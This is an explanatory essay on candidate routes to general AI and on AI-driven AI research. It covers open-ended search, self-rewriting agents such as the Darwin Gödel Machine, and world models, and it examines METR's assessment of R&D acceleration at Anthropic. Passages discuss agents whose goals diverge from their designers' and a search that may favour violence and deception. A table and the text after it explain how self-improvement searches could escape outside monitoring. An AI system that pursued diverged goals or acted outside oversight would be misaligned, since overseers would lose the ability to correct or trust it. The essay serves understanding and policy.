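3. It copies the network that did best and trains the copy on the new course, while the original goes on training on the old one.
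4. From time to time, it tries networks from other courses. If a newcomer does better than the network already there, a copy of the newcomer takes its place.

The last step helps when a network is stuck. Suppose a robot crosses flat ground by shuffling on one knee. More training on flat ground only makes it shuffle faster. A copy that has to get over stumps may learn to stand up, and when it returns to the flat course it can outrun the original. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues note in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that POET's robots eventually managed courses that direct training could not solve.

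Clune thinks very ambitious goals usually need such detours. Breeding bacteria for their scores on an IQ test would be hopeless, because every bacterium would get the same score. Rewarding engineers for slightly faster cookers would not have led to the microwave oven, which came from work on radar.

But POET can vary only the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps and obstacles in its courses, so it can't create a course with a door or a different kind of task, such as a mathematics problem. A search that led to general AI would need a far larger range of possible tasks, most of which would be worthless.

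### Whether people would know it when they saw it

Clune says open-ended search avoids having to define or measure general AI, because "we will know it when we see it". Evolution is a good precedent, since it produced intelligence without any definition of it.

However, the search still needs a rule for deciding which tasks to keep. A rule based on difficulty is nearly enough for obstacle courses. But endless other possible tasks are neither too easy nor too hard and still pointless, such as laying out cutlery in a slightly different arrangement. So the designer has to define what makes a task interesting, instead of defining intelligence. Clune suggests rewarding tasks on which earlier learning helps and further learning is possible, but says he does not have the answer.

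In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use a language model to help choose an agent's training tasks. Their system favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed, then asks the model which of them a person would find interesting, and makes the boring ones a thousand times less likely to be chosen. They tested it in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, with 15 useful tasks mixed with 90 boring ones (such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood) and 1,023 extremely hard ones. The agent did better than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by success rate alone. But the researchers had decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, and the experiment shows that the model's choices largely matched theirs. It doesn't show that the model would recognise a valuable task nobody had thought of.

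*TerraLingua* (2026) identifies a related problem with measuring open-endedness. Most definitions require researchers to choose in advance which features to look at, but the important novelty may appear in others.

People also might not recognise general AI when they saw it. They disagree about whether Astra qualifies, even though they can question it in English. An open-ended search might produce thousands of agents that have no human language and live in worlds unlike ours. Clune warns that the first scientist to succeed may not realise it until afterwards. His approach may remove the need for a definition of general AI during the search, but the people running it still need one to decide when to take precautions.

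### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, offer a formal definition. Imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both:

- novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], so an observer who stops learning will eventually meet something harder to predict;
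- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)], so seeing more of the past makes any later item easier to predict.

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because nothing about it is new once the viewer has learned that there is no pattern. Repeatedly switching it to an arbitrary kind of static keeps it unpredictable, but it is still not open-ended, because earlier channels do not help the viewer predict the next one. AlphaGo was open-ended within Go during training, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

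They argue that superhuman AI must, by definition, do things that no person can match, so it has to discover things that are not in its training data. A model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot indefinitely keep producing things that are new to an observer who has learned that collection. So the system will have to make guesses, test them and learn from the results, much as scientists do. They expected that training ever larger models on passively collected data would soon stop being enough.

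This describes the models of 2024 better than current ones, which also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. The definition also makes the word "essential" hard to defend. If a superhuman system made discoveries that nobody could follow, people could not learn from it, so it would not be open-ended for them, but it would still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system would no longer count as open-ended for human observers, and they regard keeping people able to understand it as a safety requirement. It might still be open-ended for a cleverer observer, but people could not check that. Most jobs don't require endless invention, so general AI, as opposed to superhuman AI, may not require it either.

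In practice, open-ended systems have tended to stop producing new behaviour. Google DeepMind's AdA agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues blame the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network.

Compute is the other difficulty. Evolution used an enormous amount of it, as Clune acknowledges. He predicted that researchers could work out what environments contribute to evolution and imitate that with a tiny fraction of the compute, so that they would not need "a planet-sized computer". Nobody knows how large the reduction would be, but a factor of only a thousand would probably be far too small for the approach to work.

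### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone could control an open-ended search. They distinguish what the experimenter wants (the ideal objective), what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives), and what the resulting agents pursue (the agent incentives).

Evolution shows how far the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives can diverge. If we treat a beneficial general intelligence as the ideal objective, the explicit incentives were to survive and reproduce, and the agent incentives were drives such as hunger and sexual desire. People now satisfy those drives in ways that don't help them survive or reproduce, such as eating junk food and having sex with contraception. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is usually a direct translation of the goal, such as a higher score for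 more accurate answers. In open-ended search, the reward is only a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something good, so there is more room for error.

Ecoffet and colleagues do not think such gaps are always bad. Much of what people value, including justice and art, exists because people do not try to have as many children as possible. This is uncomfortable for safety researchers, who usually try to tie a system closely to its intended goal. If an agent could outgrow a bad goal, it could presumably outgrow a good one too.

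The paper makes few recommendations but proposes several experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, split it into copies with different random numbers and see how far the copies diverge. If they diverge widely, nobody can predict what the next run will produce. Researchers could also test whether a search can find many new behaviours without ever trying a forbidden one, such as driving a robot into a wall. Interpretability is another problem, because existing tools for understanding networks may not work if the search invents a new kind of network.

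Precedents from biology are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the pest.

Clune's 2019 paper also warns that the search may favour violence and deception if agents have to compete to survive. Another of its worries is that a scientist might start an experiment, go to sleep and wake up to find that it has succeeded, because it finally combined the right ingredients with enough compute. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

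### Language models as a source of variations

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, which used to make evolving programs very slow. A language model can suggest changes that make sense. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system that uses this ability, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database, has Google's Gemini models rewrite them, runs the new versions and keeps the best. It also keeps some variety among the programs, so that versions of one early success do not crowd out the rest.

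The search uses an already trained language model and does not adjust it to the problem, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for solutions, instead of evolving the solutions directly. The language model, which takes a lot of computing power, then has to produce a good search method only once, and ordinary computers can run that method using much less.

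AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, which cut total training time by about 1%. A year later, Google said that AlphaEvolve had improved error correction in DNA sequencing and the accuracy of disaster predictions. These are Google's claims about its own product, which it has offered for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026.

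AlphaEvolve is not open-ended, because a person chooses each problem and writes the evaluator. Nobody can write a short evaluator that scores how close a program is to general AI. Even with an evaluator, idea generation can be a bottleneck in broader scientific fields, according to *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), which added a system that looks for ideas in published research.

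### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to AI agents that write software. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They began with a simple agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Then, 80 times over:

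1. The system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent read the logs of its own test attempts, proposed an improvement and wrote it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
4. The system kept the new agent if it could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

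The best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while the first agent solved 20%. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but modest, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing it all, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

Two comparisons suggest that the design of the search mattered. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, and when the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change could hold back everything after it. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

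Zhang and colleagues say that the SWE-bench problems were probably in the model's training data. This is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model. The experiment is a real but narrow case of recursive self-improvement, since only the software around the model improved and the system could not change its own rules for choosing and keeping agents. One run took about two weeks, and the result was still worse than the best commercial agents of the time.

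Later systems remove some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, and that performance improved in several fields. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes AC/DC, a system closer to Clune's original plan. It creates new models by combining old ones, makes the tasks harder as the models improve, and filters out gibberish and impossible tasks.

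### Searches that stall

These searches often make rapid progress and then get stuck. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model repeatedly modified the code for training a small network to predict text, with five minutes of training for each attempt. After three breakthroughs, most of its next 500 or so experiments were minor variations, and its final score was 0.956 (lower is better). The language model could generate many ideas but had no reliable way to tell which were worth trying. Another version, which also used a statistical model to estimate how promising each experiment was and how uncertain that estimate was, reached 0.934.

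*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) studies the same problem in designing molecules, choosing sentinel nodes in a network and speeding up code for AI chips. It suggests that a search can get stuck on the principle behind its early successes and keep changing only the details.

More novelty does not seem to improve results. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), an agent running GPT-5 produced solutions to machine-learning problems that were nearly twice as novel as those of human gold medallists, but the novelty did not make them perform better. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the rate at which a model found improvements predicted how well its search would end, but the novelty of its suggestions did not.

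Even the novelty that AI models produce may differ in kind from people's. Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026, *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*) had AI models take the place of people on Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The models discovered new images, but their collection differed clearly from the one people had made.

So language models have not solved the old problem of deciding what is interesting. It may be solvable, since the version with a fairly standard statistical method got further than the language model alone. But that search had a numerical score to predict, which an open-ended search lacks.

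### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, often as the result of an action. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such models could supply the environments open-ended search needs. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, learned from video how to generate simple, playable game worlds. LeCun thinks that language models are the wrong design and that world models are the main route to human-level intelligence.

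LeCun does not want the model to predict every pixel. If a ball rolls behind a tree and is equally likely to come out on either side, a model that minimises its average error per pixel will predict a faint ball on both sides. It will also waste effort on the movement of every leaf. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes predictions in a learned representation:

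1. An encoder turns the current video frame into a list of numbers, z.
2. A predictor takes z and an action, such as moving a robot's arm to the left, and outputs a guess, ẑ′, at the numbers for the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into z′, and training reduces the distance between ẑ′ and z′.

The encoder can then ignore the leaves. It could also give every frame the same numbers, which would make every prediction correct but useless, so designers add a safeguard, such as a penalty if the numbers vary too little. To plan, the robot tries out many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

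In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in laboratories it had no recordings from, and Meta reported that it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is impressive for so little robot data, but people supplied pictures of the goal and, for longer tasks, of the steps along the way. The approach still lacks a way to break a large goal into smaller ones without such help. It is also unclear how a model could learn to understand contracts from video, since a contract looks much the same whether or not it is legally valid.

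### Brain emulation and cognitive architectures

Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain. Researchers would slice and scan it, trace every neuron and connection, work out how each one behaves, and run the result on a computer. A faithful enough copy would be general AI. Clune calls this the mimic path and doubts that it will be the fastest, because it reproduces all the brain's computationally demanding detail even where something simpler would do the same job.

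The main thing missing is data about living brains. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but a diagram alone does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on this map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, so wiring can be surprisingly informative. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

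A hand-designed cognitive architecture is a set of separate parts, such as a working memory, a long-term memory and a store of rules, with a fixed cycle that connects them. In Soar, which researchers have developed since the 1980s, the program finds the rules that match the contents of working memory and uses them to choose its next step. If the rules don't determine a next step, the program treats the impasse as a new problem, solves it and saves the solution as another rule. This approach is difficult because people have to supply most of the initial knowledge and make all the parts work together. Clune wrote in 2019 that successful attempts to combine AI components had involved only about six to thirteen of them.

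Language models have made this approach more practical, because they supply the general knowledge that programmers used to write by hand. Many AI agents are now simple cognitive architectures built around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine is some evidence that people don't have to design these agents themselves. Its best agent roughly matched the best verified open-source agent on SWE-bench and did far better than a popular hand-designed agent on Polyglot.

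### What outsiders could see

The routes differ in how much warning they would give:

| Route | What outsiders could probably see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search from scratch | Published experiments, and huge computing bills if it needs as much compute as sceptics expect | A small team that finds the right ingredients |
| Language models with evolutionary search | Benchmark scores, and heavy use of a developer's model | Use inside a company, or with downloaded models |
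| World models | Large purchases of chips, and robot demonstrations | How much a model can do before anyone connects it to a robot |
| Brain emulation | Scanning centres, and maps of larger and larger brains | The final simulation, once somebody has the map |
| Cognitive architectures | A very large team, if there are many parts to combine | A small project built around an existing model |

Brain emulation would probably give the most warning, because an emulation of a mouse brain should come long before one of a human brain, and the scanning needs specialised equipment. World models would give less warning, but training a big one takes the same chips as training a language model, so officials could watch for both in the same way.

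Searches that use language models are much harder to see. Google was already using AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip designs and AI training when it announced the system, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code*. Outsiders heard about it only because Google chose to tell them. The Darwin Gödel Machine sent requests to commercial models for two weeks, so the companies running those models could in principle have noticed. But *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a free system similar to AlphaEvolve that gets good results with open-weight models, so a team could run the whole search on its own computers. A limit on training compute would miss all of these searches.

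These agents can also improve without any visible work by the people running them. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, although nobody had changed its code. The original agent solved 19% with the same new model. An outsider who tested the new model only with simple software would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

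## AI systems that do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around a language model. The leading AI companies now use their models for the much larger job of helping to build the next ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote about 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 (cited in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

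Work on AI systems that do AI research can be a candidate for producing general AI even if no present model is general, because it can speed up every other route. A model that is good at AI research could write the training code for a larger language model, invent and filter tasks for an open-ended search, or try out designs for a world model. It would help less with brain emulation, because it could trace neurons in the scans but not speed up the slicing of the brain.

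How much this matters depends on how much of the research AI does, and on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

### Assistance, delegated projects and full automation

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected AI to become good at programming first, then more independent, and eventually capable of scientific discovery. Field and colleagues divide this into three stages, which amount to:

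- Assistance: a researcher decides what to try, and AI helps her do it faster, for example by writing the code for an experiment.
- Delegated projects: she hands over a whole piece of work, such as finding out whether a new way of filtering the training data helps, but still chooses the question and judges the answer.
- Full automation: AI chooses the questions, runs the experiments and acts on the results, and nobody has to be involved.

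One professor expected that at the last stage people would be the bottleneck, and that "the companies will try to remove the humans".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation. The company wrote that it had not reached that point, and that this outcome was not inevitable.

Dean Ball makes a similar distinction in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. This is very common. For example, smiths used iron tools to make better iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since they don't design better brains for their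 children.

Assistance and delegated projects are both weak recursion in this sense. Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies, but almost none of strong recursion. He wants the law to require that people keep real control over AI development, but he opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. Ball works at OpenAI, which has an interest in avoiding such a ban, though he writes in a personal capacity.

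His distinction helps in deciding who is in charge, but it is a poor guide to how fast research will progress. A company whose staff approve every experiment could still move faster with each generation of models. Ball accepts this, and thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anything seen so far. In May 2026, METR (2026) made the same point in criticising Anthropic, which had argued that the risk from automated research was very low because its model could not fully automate the work. METR replied that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

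### Whether each improvement makes the next one faster

A simple equation shows what an intelligence explosion would require. Let A be the amount of research that AI systems can do in a day, counting today's amount as 1, and suppose that they do all of it. Then:

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, and k sets the overall pace. Better systems get through more research each day, which raises the exponent r, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers it.

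In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, we get:

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times as much | 1.4 years | 4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times as much | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

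When r is 0.5, each doubling needs 2.8 times as much research as the last, but the systems are only twice as productive, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. A still rises, and eventually reaches a thousand times its present value, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 1.5, the doublings keep getting faster, and infinitely many would fit into about 3.4 years. The speed explosion that Chalmers describes is the case where r is 2. The equation has to stop being accurate at some point, perhaps long before A has grown a thousandfold.

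Good's intelligence explosion therefore requires r to stay above 1 for long enough to matter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for AI research as a whole.

The model also treats AI as the only researcher. At present people do much of the work, so the feedback is weaker. If a new programming assistant made every researcher twice as fast, but the next three assistants were no more useful for research than the first, k would double once and the later assistants would not raise it further.

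### Waiting for the computers

Researchers also need compute to run their experiments, and a company can't get this by having better ideas. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but says that others there disagree with him, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, making researchers twice as fast makes research only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55 = 1.46). To double the pace of research, they would have to be about 3.5 times as fast.

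This changes the figures in the table a lot, and a lack of chips could end an explosion even if the AI researchers were brilliant. With r at 1.5 and no growth in compute, each doubling would take 97% as long as the last instead of 71%, and ten doublings would take almost nine years. With r at 1, growth would slow down instead of staying exponential, and ten doublings would take about 59 years instead of ten.

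The rule may still be too generous, because it sets no upper limit on how much fast thinking can speed up research. If a project spends 40% of its time waiting for training runs that can't be shortened, doing everything else instantly would make it only 2.5 times as fast. AI systems that do research also compete with their own experiments for chips, since both run on the same kind of hardware.

But Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by this rule would make research about 1.6 times faster each year with no help from AI. Good researchers can also learn more from each experiment or get more out of the same chips. So the need for compute makes a sudden explosion of progress inside one building less likely, but it doesn't rule out several years of very fast progress at companies that can keep buying hardware.

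### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

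METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw an unusual amount of internal data. Its list of that data, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, employee surveys, and records of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and Anthropic did not offer access.

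METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

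The unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models from the day most employees could use them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published alongside its model Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models. People who saw only the public models could reasonably have thought the trend had hardly changed.

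The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most versions of the analysis fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Anthropic.

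METR's overall conclusion is less precise than the calculation. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a clear way of marking the result.

According to thezvi, METR's researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a modest reason to trust them, since they were not trying to confirm something they already believed.

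### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. The 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about the answer.

METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that training compute was not growing any faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

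AI mostly contributed as an assistant. One employee said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

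None of this shows that r is above 1. METR only compared one rate of improvement with another. If equal steps on the index stand for equal percentage gains in ability, a steady climb means that r is 1, and a steeper but equally steady climb just means a larger k. A climb that kept getting steeper would be evidence of a runaway process. According to Brinsa, the newest models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a one-off jump, but the pace may have changed only once. One year of results from a handful of models is too little to tell whether it will keep increasing.

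### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found especially informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where the removals affected its conclusions, but not what the evidence was. It wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

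Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions, so it has probably softened its criticism.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair point if the details do explain the acceleration, but we would also expect a company to say it if it only wanted to protect its business.

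Anthropic's own publications had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though the company may have wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. In August, it said that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models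 had crossed an early-warning threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to its safety policy. A company report can't replace an independent one, but it could address some of the criticism by giving acceleration figures for separate stages of training, which METR's public version lacks. McCandlish's reasons for the redactions suggest that Anthropic won't explain in much detail where the acceleration comes from.

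### Staff estimates and lines of code

The largest figures come from Anthropic's employees. In informal emoji polls in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate was about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

METR had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its model was not dangerous. The sample was small, the questions were poorly worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". So METR has distrusted such surveys whether the answers were alarming or reassuring.

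People seem to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR let software developers use AI on only some tasks, chosen at random. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had little experience with the tools, which are now much better, so the result doesn't show that AI still slows programmers down. METR can't easily repeat the experiment, because developers have become too unwilling to work without AI.

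In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. They typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If someone makes three charts a day instead of one, she has tripled her output, but the extra two may not be worth much.

Anthropic reported a typical estimate from its staff in March that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI was as useful to the company as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, without getting tired. The author thought this very unlikely.

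Kwa tried to avoid opinions altogether by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest calculation goes like this:

1. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the coding.
2. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time spent on coding.
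3. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa shows that researchers' limited time to think about results reduces the value of extra code less than one might expect. If thinking were a severe bottleneck, researchers would have moved their time from coding to thinking. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for thinking. Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions.

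A worse problem is that the new code may not be as good as the old. In METR's experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If all of Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's estimate of the gain in output falls to a factor of about two. Researchers also write code for things they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from his own office include making a web page for watching agents work and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks".

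Kwa settled on about 2.5. By Greenblatt's rule, this would make research as a whole about 1.7 times as fast with the same compute. METR found a similar speedup four months later using a completely different method. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, because Kwa had to guess the share of time spent on coding and the exponents in the rule are also estimates.

### Whole projects and open questions

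Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on projects they delegate to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted as led by Claude. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

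Six months of growth from almost nothing is a weak basis for such a forecast. A company will hand over the most suitable projects first, and the rest may be much harder to delegate. The graph could still rise as fast as Todd expects, but it could also flatten once Claude has taken over everything easy to specify.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that needs help with most of its longer tasks can still be well worth using, especially if a company can run thousands of copies, but the company would need enough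 people to help with all of them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had to design the experiments, run them and draw conclusions. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results.

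The agents completed all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents did not use feedback well or change course when an approach had clearly failed. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that agents can learn by trial and error which hypotheses are worth considering, or what evidence would settle a question.

Two papers are a very small sample, and Opus 4.8 is older than the internal models that METR assessed. But the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that AI is now very useful for carrying out other people's research ideas but much worse at deciding what to research. A good research director might spend only an hour a week on such decisions, but if AI can't make them, a company that automated everything else could use a lot of compute on the wrong questions.

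### Compute spending and benchmark scores

Some critics think METR's study shows less than its readers assume. Ball mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among them. They complained that the study lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which had grown even faster than its models' abilities.

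METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of the second complaint. Ball points out that companies also use compute to run their models, and that this use has grown enormously since 2024. Anthropic's AI assistants write code, design experiments and generate training data, all of which takes chips.

This objection is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration was free, but not that AI caused it. If a company pays for a million hours of work by AI agents and its research speeds up as a result, AI still caused the speedup. The spending does affect the forecast, because progress that depends on buying more chips every year can go only as fast as money and chip production allow, whereas Good's intelligence explosion would need only better ideas.

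Compute for experiments is a harder case, because a company that ran more experiments would probably make faster progress even if no AI system had helped to design them. METR's public statement covers only training compute, and the removed evidence may or may not cover other compute.

Salvaggio mainly objects that the benchmarks contain only problems with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning best. So Anthropic could double its pace on the index without getting any faster at the other work that AI research requires. METR acknowledges much of this, saying that the link between the index and real-world ability is uncertain and that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum.

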